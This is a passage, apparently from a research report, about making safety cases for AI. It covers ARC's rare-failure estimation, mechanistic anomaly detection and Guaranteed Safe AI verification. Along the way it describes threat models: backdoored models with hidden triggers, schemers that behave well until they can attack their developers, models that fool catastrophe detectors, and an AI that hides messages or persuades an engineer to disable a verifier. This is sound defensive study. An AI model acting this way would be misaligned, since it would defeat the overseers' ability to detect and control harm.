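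### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer, using a limited number of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling, though the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

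The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers, and the leading entries were mostly versions of ARC's third-order method combined with small learned networks. Phase 1 then raised the number of layers to 32, with a compute budget equal to about 65,000 runs of the network (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling.

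*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method over sampling fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32, where the method had also become unstable. The fourth-order method needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory and crashed. One entrant traced the problem with depth to errors in the estimated averages, which pass through each layer without shrinking and so build up over all 32. Another team reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that a sampler scored 23 times better than the analytic estimator the team had started with.

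Calculations from the weights still helped improve samplers. One entrant calculated the average activity of a layer partway through the network, compared it with the average in the samples, and used the gap to correct the final estimate. This made the sampler about 2.4 times more efficient. The survey can't explain the best scores, however, because the leaders had published nothing about their methods.

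This result is evidence against ARC's current algorithms more than against the matching sampling principle, which concerns the best algorithm anyone could find. But these networks were untrained, so they lacked the learned structure that is supposed to make trained networks hard to estimate. Even so, many entrants worked for a few weeks without producing a published mechanistic method that beat good sampling.

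For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. If the conjectured error formula is right, the error depends on the ratio of depth to width. This ratio fell from 1 in 8 to 1 in 64, the same ratio as in ARC's own tests with 4 layers. By September, methods that tracked third-order cumulants and part of the fourth order were again close to the top of the public leaderboard. Submissions closed on 17 October, with the winners due to be announced on 15 November.

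Large language models are not especially deep for their width. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers of width 12,288, a ratio of 1 to 128, so depth may be less of an obstacle for them than Phase 1 suggests. A bigger difference from random networks is that their weights are trained. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each step of training as the inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current algorithm would drop them.

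## Bounding rare failures in trained networks

A safety case is about a trained network, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder to analyse than the random ones it has handled so far. The premise it eventually hopes to supply is that a trained model $M$, on inputs $x$ from a stated distribution $D$, causes a catastrophe with probability below a stated figure $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1] < \delta$$

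$C$ is a catastrophe detector, a program that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. When the probability of a catastrophic output is too small to measure by sampling, ARC calls the task of estimating it low probability estimation.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well unless its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a red team would have to write news articles from 2032 that pass the model's checks. With a good estimator, the team would only need to fill in the details at random, so that a small fraction of the possible articles would pass. An estimator that found the checks in the weights, such as one for the president's name, could then combine their probabilities, as in ARC's example of three independent conditions, to estimate the chance of bad behaviour even if none of the team's articles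 triggered it.

### The plan

Michael Winer of ARC set out the whole plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026):

1. Monitor training and detect each piece of structure as it forms in the network.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs, to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

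The last step extends adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad outputs and train the model on them. In ARC's version, the attacker searches for distributions with a high estimated rate of catastrophe, without needing to find an actual example of one.

### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the third step on very small language models. In place of a catastrophe, they used an easily defined event, in which the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings, scraps of Python and English words. They ran each combination of model and input type 4.3 billion times to find target tokens with true probabilities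 between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to computation equivalent to 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would usually find no instances of the event.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which changes the input distribution to make the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is a million times more likely under the new distribution, each sample of it counts for only a millionth as much. One method raises the probability of each input token that makes the rare output more likely. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together make the output more likely.

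A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), is closer to ARC's theory. It runs the model on random inputs, records the activity of the last hidden layer and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and QLD uses sorting to count those that produce the target without listing them all.

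Both importance sampling methods beat QLD. QLD beat a simple Gaussian fit, which was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

The searches probably did better because the bad inputs were easy to find. The models are tiny, the inputs are a few dozen tokens long, and gradients show which tokens matter. Once a search has found typical bad inputs, the correction requires no assumption about the network's internals. QLD requires the assumption that uncorrelated parts are independent, which is crude because they can still depend on each other. QLD also ignores the structure of every layer before the last.

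Searching for inputs can't always be the best method. It is infeasible to find an input that the hash function SHA-256 maps to a given output, but if we treat the function as random, we immediately know that a random input has a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of producing that output. A model's failure could depend on such a function, which would make its trigger infeasible to find. Still, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, points out in *Low Probability Estimation* that the study is a negative result for ARC's own methods.

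Later work makes the ranking less clear. The searches often found no bad inputs for the rarest tokens and so estimated a probability of zero, where Wu and Hilton's score is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and added a new method. It starts with many possible activations of the last layer, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If each round keeps half, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion.

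When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates more, QLD beat it, because QLD tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's score is of this second kind, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. That suits a safety case, where an overestimate is the safer mistake. The worst result is an estimate of zero from a failed search, which is no more informative than a test that found no failures. The new method doesn't vindicate ARC's approach, because it still relies on sampling, although it samples from a fitted distribution of activations.

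Researchers are also extending sampling to larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes proven lower bounds on such probabilities, which remain useful even when the probabilities are extremely small. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but a safety case needs an upper bound.

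### How large a network ARC can explain

The second step of the plan depends on explaining what a network has learned in training. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

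ARC uses surprise accounting to judge whether an explanation of a network's accuracy is complete. The total surprise is one bit for each time the explanation relies on a check that could have gone either way, plus any surprise about the accuracy that remains after the explanation. The explanation is complete if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

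The simplest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and gets the answer wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 bits to check the signs of the ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits to check which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of the input space.
- 22 bits to check that in two other regions the coefficients agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$, at 11 bits per region.

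The last check also gives the error rate, about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000. A few calculations therefore replace tens of thousands of runs. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC believes it more or less understands this network.

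ARC does not fully understand the third network, which has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and has an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. They keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving one number out. Most of the other 11 are connected to too many neurons to separate in this way, and checking every region of the input space is no longer feasible. ARC has not been able to use this partial understanding to estimate the accuracy well. Sampling is also hard to beat here, since 10,000 runs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

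ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution. Large language models have millions of times as many parameters, and they can easily do the same task.

### Whether explanations can be found at all

Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything surprising about a computation has an explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

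Matolcsi doubts both bets. One difficult case for the first is the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC could not find a simple reason why it should be.

Matolcsi objects to the second bet because an automated search might explain the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the deepest explanation might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the network that could hide deception.

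A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan no longer requires this kind of choice. Because ARC now wants one explanation of the whole network, it can leave unimportant, unstructured details to the estimator's own computation. The researcher conceded that this makes the plan look more ambitious. The change also leaves ARC without a worked example. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

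ARC conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The counterexample does not refute the weaker matching sampling principle.

### Probabilities smaller than the error

Matolcsi describes Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, appear in its input. A distribution that fills in random numbers of the right length gives the correct factors a probability of around $10^{-300}$. Even if the estimator detected the danger, this probability would be too small to distinguish from the estimator's errors, and training against the estimate would do nothing.

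ARC accepts this, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. Hilton suggests that a developer might describe the distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs that a hash function maps to a long string of zeros, even if nobody can find such an input. Similarly, a developer could ask about inputs that contain the correct factors without knowing the factors. That might solve the RSA example, but only if someone already suspected this kind of trigger.

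Matolcsi worries more about ordinary behaviour. One example is the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi sees no hope of adding them up. ARC usually answered that its estimates only have to be as good as what the model itself "knows", but after more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not say what that meant.

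Training a model to lower its estimated probability of failure favours safe models, but also models whose danger the estimator misses. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists a related risk, that the way researchers search for an explanation may bias the estimate.

### Real inputs have no formula

An estimator needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the requests that a chatbot will receive. In another of Matolcsi's examples, a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sample prompts. If they are independent, all three coincide with probability

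$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}$$

But if untrue prompts also tend to be unkind and unnecessary, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5,000, which is 25 million times greater. The weights may contain no information about this correlation, because it is a fact about the people who write the prompts.

ARC treats the model and its data differently. Winer accepts that developers have to measure how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. Training has optimised the model to look good, and possibly to deceive people, but nobody has optimised the data to do so unless someone has tampered with it. Developers may therefore sample the inputs as long as they analyse the model from its weights.

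Matolcsi asks which facts a developer can accept from measurement instead of deducing them from the network. Nobody expects to deduce that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", but a developer must not accept "this model behaves well when asked to" as one more measured fact. The 2026 reply is that ARC prefers the simplest facts from which it can derive the model's behaviour. The fact about "Obama" is simple, while the one about good behaviour is about as complicated as the model itself. The rule seems sensible, but ARC has spent very little time on the problem, and the rule does not supply the missing correlation between untrue and unkind prompts.

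### Deliberately hidden structure

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from running it on the inputs they try. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

The plan is therefore to monitor training from the beginning, before anything can obscure the structure. Matolcsi raises the case of a company that only fine-tunes a base model it built years earlier, and reports that ARC thought this could be fatal to the plan.

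### A catastrophe detector that can be fooled

ARC suggests building the detector from a team of GPT-5s that carefully investigates an output for anything suspicious. The detector can be slow because the developer uses it only to define what the estimator should estimate, and doesn't run it on every output in deployment.

The premise covers only the catastrophes that the detector would catch. If the model can fool the detector, training against the estimate may teach the model to cause harms that the detector misses. Matolcsi also questions whether a trusted model would stay trustworthy while many copies of it deliberate for a very long time. Wu and Hilton add that when the range of inputs is very wide, catastrophe has to be defined strictly enough that a harmless model never meets the definition by accident. Winer considers the most neglected part of ARC's agenda to be the question of what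 to align a model to.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC's main idea for catching a model that fools its overseers is mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of cameras watching a diamond in a vault. During training, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. The method would record this explanation and raise an alarm if the cameras showed the diamond for another reason, such as tampering.

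Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* argues that nobody knows how to define "another reason". Suppose a robber attacks with nanobots for the first time, and the AI guarding a diamond shoots them down with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the alarm might go off. Matolcsi suspects even an unfamiliar drill could trigger it. The method might also miss a real betrayal. A scheming model that behaves well to gain power, and later attacks its developers to gain more, has arguably acted for the same reason throughout.

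ARC proposed a test for tampering that removes half of the AI's actions and checks whether the cameras still agree. If the AI was tampering, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. If it was guarding the vault honestly, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will agree. The test fails when the robber attacks the cameras too, because removing half of an honest defence then also makes them disagree, and ARC had no solution to this problem.

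Simpler versions have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors based on models' internal features. Some separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

### The odds of success

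Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically, extend the method to real data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. In 2025, Matolcsi put the chance at about zero and reported that people at ARC usually said 10% to 20%.

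Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The case for such a long shot is that the alternatives may fail too. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

If ARC is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. The 432-parameter network would be a good test. If ARC still can't match sampling on it by then, even a 10% chance of success will look too high.

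### The four questions

The premise limits how often the model triggers the catastrophe detector on a stated distribution of inputs, and it could allow for some distribution shift. If no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in real use as in the stated distribution, an estimate of one in a trillion on the stated distribution means a rate of at most one in a billion in use. Attackers who choose their own inputs can easily exceed that factor.

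The estimate is reliable only if the explanation includes all the structure that matters, the input distribution has the right correlations, and the detector can't be fooled. It is also unreliable if training selected a model whose danger the estimator misses.

Developers could check the method by comparing its estimates with brute-force sampling. For small transformers, billions of runs are enough to check probabilities down to about one in a billion, but few developers could do that many long runs of a frontier agent. For events too rare to check by sampling, developers would have to assume that the method stays accurate, which is risky. QLD's overestimates, for instance, were worst for the rarest tokens.

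The premise would rule out catastrophes too rare to appear in tests, including those caused by a model that behaves safely until it has an opportunity to cause harm. To cover that case, the stated distribution would have to include such opportunities often enough for the estimator to detect the danger.

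## Proving a system safe against a model of the world

Estimating a network's failures from its weights requires an explanation of the network, which nobody can yet produce for a large model. Guaranteed Safe AI does not need such an explanation. It treats the AI as an untrusted source of proposals, and a proposal takes effect only after it is proved safe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

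For each state of the world and each action, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, much like a hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism. A guarantee takes the form

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } P \text{ that the world model allows}$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million and the period is an hour, the guarantee is that the system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of violating the specification in the next hour, whatever the world does within the limits of the model. A proof that no violation can happen is the special case $\delta = 0$.

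### One proposal, from the AI to the road

Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres behind another car travelling at the same speed. Every second, the AI proposes its next action. The specification is that it must never hit the car ahead. In the world model, the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s², and the AI's car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more. A simple backup controller can only brake hard.

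The verifier accepts a proposal if the backup could still stop the car safely afterwards. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can straight away. The gap must then be at least

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2a}$$

where $x$ is how far the AI's car travels during the next second, $v$ is its speed at the end of that second, $b = 6$ is its weakest braking, $u = 20$ is the speed of the car ahead and $a = 8$ is that car's hardest braking.

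1. The AI proposes to speed up by 2 m/s². Its car would travel 21 metres, reach 22 m/s and need another 40.3 metres to stop, while the car ahead could stop within 25. The gap would have to be 36.3 metres, so the verifier rejects the proposal.
2. The AI proposes to hold its speed instead. This needs a gap of 28.3 metres. The proof succeeds, and the car holds its speed for a second.
3. If the AI had found no acceptable proposal in time, the backup would have braked, which needs a gap of only 8.3 metres.

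The verifier only ever has to check one second of driving and one stop. The argument still covers a trip of any length, because every accepted proposal leaves the car in a state from which the backup can stop it. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, recommends designs like this to people who worry that proofs will cover only short periods.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

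| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
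| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using internal states as well |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
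| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of trusted code can check a proof that no person could read. A system can also mix levels, for instance by using a stronger model of its sensors than of the people around it.

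The car's proof is at level 10, since anyone can redo the arithmetic. Its weakness is the two assumptions about braking.

### How an error in the model enters the bound

Suppose rain means the AI's car can brake at only 4 m/s². It would now need a gap of 45 metres to hold its speed safely, but the verifier has just let it do so at 30 metres. The car may crash even though the proof is still valid.

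Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a proof that covers $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the proof itself allows a chance $\delta$ of failure, for instance because of noisy sensors, the two risks add up:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le \delta + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx \delta + n\varepsilon$$

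An hour's drive is 3,600 steps. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at 0.01%, the bound is 0.37%, almost all of it from possible errors in the model. For 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, this would allow 37 crashes a day. The real number should be much lower, because the bound counts every error in the model as a crash, and most errors would not cause one.

The same calculation about clean records now applies to the world model instead of the AI. To support a claim by observation alone that the total risk over a million steps is below 0.1%, the developer again needs three billion clean trials, which here means 95 years of driving without a departure from the model.

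This is still an improvement. The data can come from any car, including those with human drivers, before the AI drives at all. The 10,000 cars would collect three billion seconds in under three months. Those seconds are not independent, though, because one storm can make the model wrong for hours. Engineers also know a good deal about tyres from physics, and tyres behave the same way whether or not they are being tested.

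The AI can make these data unreliable by changing the world it acts in. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. The AI may also exploit errors in the model, just as an agent may exploit errors in a guardrail. The value of $\varepsilon$ has to hold in the situations the AI brings about, which may be much worse than average.

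### Cautious models

A proof can use an inexact model, such as one that over-approximates the world by allowing everything that could really happen and perhaps much else. Ammann's example is a model whose only constraint on a temperature is that it stays below 50. This model is sound if the real temperature never reaches 50, even if it would forecast the temperature badly.

In the car example, a more cautious model allows for weaker brakes. The price is a longer gap.

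| What the model allows | Gap needed to hold speed |
|---|---|
| Own car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, car ahead at up to 8 | 28.3 m |
| Own car at 4 or more, car ahead at up to 8 (rain) | 45 m |
| Own car at 1 or more, car ahead at up to 8 | 195 m |
| Own car at 1 or more, car ahead at up to 1.2 (ice) | 53.3 m |

The third row is needlessly cautious, because it combines ice under one car with a dry road under the other. A set of separate models for dry, wet and icy roads avoids this. The verifier must then check that a proposal is safe under all three, and a gap of 53.3 metres is enough.

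No human-readable model could predict a driver accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues would have the world model include a range of things the driver might do, and the proof must cover them all. For example, the model can allow the driver ahead to brake at any moment for any reason. It is still possible to prove the car behind safe because the tyres limit how hard the car ahead can brake.

A sound model still has to include every relevant event. The example leaves out the possibility of a lorry pulling out of a side road, and cautious assumptions about the brakes can't make up for that omission.

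Training a model on data doesn't solve this either, since a model can predict well and still be a poor basis for a safety claim. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that such models mostly learn correlations, while safety engineers need to know what would happen if conditions changed. For example, if drivers slow down in fog, the data may contain few serious crashes in fog, but that is no evidence that an AI could safely keep its speed. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the error.

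The last protection is to keep checking the model during use. A runtime monitor compares observations with what the model allows and switches to the backup when they disagree. The switch can come too late. If the car is 30 metres behind when the monitor detects ice, even immediate braking needs 33.3 metres in the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the backup to have its own world model with weaker assumptions, which here would mean staying further back from the start.

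Runtime monitoring is useful even with a safety guarantee, because the guarantee depends on a condition and the monitor checks whether that condition still holds. One critic, who called monitoring an excellent idea, was too quick to argue that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

### What engineers have verified

Formal verification has worked best on software, where the world model describes a computer that people designed. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with about 8,500 lines of code. Its developers wrote 165,000 lines of proof by hand, or about 19 for every line of code. The project took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable proof libraries. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), seL4 and other verified components later withstood sustained red-team attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with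 a crew.

The effort of proving a system correct grows quickly with its size. Chip designers needed 7.5 hours of computing to prove that one design divides double-precision numbers correctly, and they still rely on simulation for larger designs. AI produces code much faster than people can verify it. Ammann cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, work that would take engineers 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, the proof for a program of that length would have about 310,000 lines. Whether AI can also write such proofs is a separate question.

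Verification has so far worked only on small neural networks. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, thinks proving bounds on a transformer's behaviour is unlikely to be practical, and Ammann agrees that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model. Both would check the model's outputs instead.

Ammann accepts that a direct proof of stability may not be feasible, even for a neural network that controls a power grid. Engineers can instead train a second function, a neural certificate, whose existence implies that the system is stable. The value of a typical certificate falls at every step until the system settles. A certificate is hard to find and much easier to check, though the check still relies on a model of the grid.

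### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, put £59m into a programme that Dalrymple directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields behind a verified gatekeeper. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the planned test domains. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams won funding for this part of the programme in April 2025.

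In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18m project to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. Ammann, now the programme's director, wrote in the revised plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

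ARIA is spending £22m on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further round, advertised in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, is worth £2.5m to £3.5m per team. A separate red team will attack what the teams build. The programme ends in late 2027.

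ARIA's theorists have worked directly on cautious world models. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes their task as defining languages that can soundly over-approximate many kinds of system. It also lists a project of Kosoy's that is now closed. The progress ARIA describes on physical systems is still preparatory. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and begun to work with industrial partners.

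ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress, not because of any failure to model the physical world. Even so, the programme will now test the method mainly on software, where an accurate world model is easiest to get.

### The dispute over the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that the method can give strong guarantees anywhere else in the near future. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with formally verified software. The proof covered bugs in the code but did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. Makers of autonomous vehicles also use formal verification, but they don't offer proof that their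 cars will never crash.

Dickson expects the difficulty to be far greater for the most serious threats. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would apparently require simulating a virus in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would be just as hard. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of one brain.

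A commenter objected that this criticism applies to a much stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made, since one of their examples was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Omohundro would go further and let the machine make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, so that the proof would be about the machine and the board would be responsible for the biology.

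Ammann's own reply relies on over-approximation. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it is not infectious. The test would also forbid some useful gene therapies. This answers Dickson's demand for a full simulation, since nobody has to simulate a body, but it needs a model of protein binding that never misses a match, and it covers only viral infection, which is just one way DNA can do harm. Ammann concedes that the wider scheme is beyond current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the biology that such proposals require "wildly past the state of the art".

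Side effects make safety hard to prove even for software. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that a program could carry a proof that attackers cannot subvert it, but asks how anyone could prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database by sending harmless-looking requests. That proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. Omohundro tells another commenter that the aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. This is more achievable because each owner has to model only their own system.

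Human psychology is the hardest case. A commenter asked Ammann how to over-approximate it soundly, which means modelling it without leaving out any reaction people could actually have, or how to specify that an AI won't exploit it. Tyres and brakes limit what a driver can do, but a person who reads a persuasive message might do almost anything a person can do. If a world model allowed for all those reactions, almost no message could be proved safe.

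Ammann mostly avoids the problem by restricting where the method applies. It suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann also partly addresses the risk that an AI hides messages or manipulation in its output. If the verifier requires a proof that the solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. This could work for a scheduling problem with a single cheapest solution but not for a research report.

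Critics complain that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to argue that the method matters, but turn to closed domains to argue that it is feasible. This is a fair criticism of some advocates. Ammann makes the more modest claim that many narrow applications could together do a lot of useful work and protect critical infrastructure while more general systems remain unsafe. Dickson's examples don't refute that claim, but even if it is true, the general-purpose assistants that most people use would still have no guarantee.

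Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan needs only one route that works, and the planner can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every route. They reply more convincingly that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so others can challenge them.

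### The four questions

The premise would be that the system's outputs have at most a $\delta + n\varepsilon$ chance of causing a forbidden effect over a stated period.

The safety argument assumes that the real world stays within the model except with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, even when the AI chooses the situation. It also assumes that the specification forbids the right things, and that nothing the AI does can reach the world without passing the verifier. A misconfigured network could violate the last assumption, as one did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

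Checking the proof is the easiest step. Checking the model takes experiments, expert audits and records from use, and the value of $\varepsilon$ will often be a matter of judgement. Somebody must also confirm that the physical system matches the one described in the proof. Dickson expects this to require continuous physical inspection. Ammann proposes linking the proof to the system cryptographically, but this still requires tamper-free hardware. Engineers could plausibly do all of this within a few years for a vehicle on a closed site or a well-understood part of a grid.

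The premise would rule out the harms that the specification names and the model covers, however rare they are and whatever the AI's motives. The AI could still cause harm by a route the model leaves out, such as persuading an engineer to switch off the verifier.

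## Writing formal safety specifications for open-ended tasks

A proof protects people only against what its specification forbids, even if the world model is perfect and the verifier never errs. Some specifications fit on one line. British homes should get between 216.2 and 253 volts, so an AI that runs a local grid could have this one:

$$216.2 \le v_i(t) \le 253 \quad \text{for every connection } i \text{ and every time } t$$

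Anyone with a voltmeter can check whether an AI keeps a voltage within set limits, and engineers who think the limits are wrong know which number to change. Now suppose the AI is an assistant that answers questions, and the rule is that it must not deceive the user.

### Three drafts of one rule

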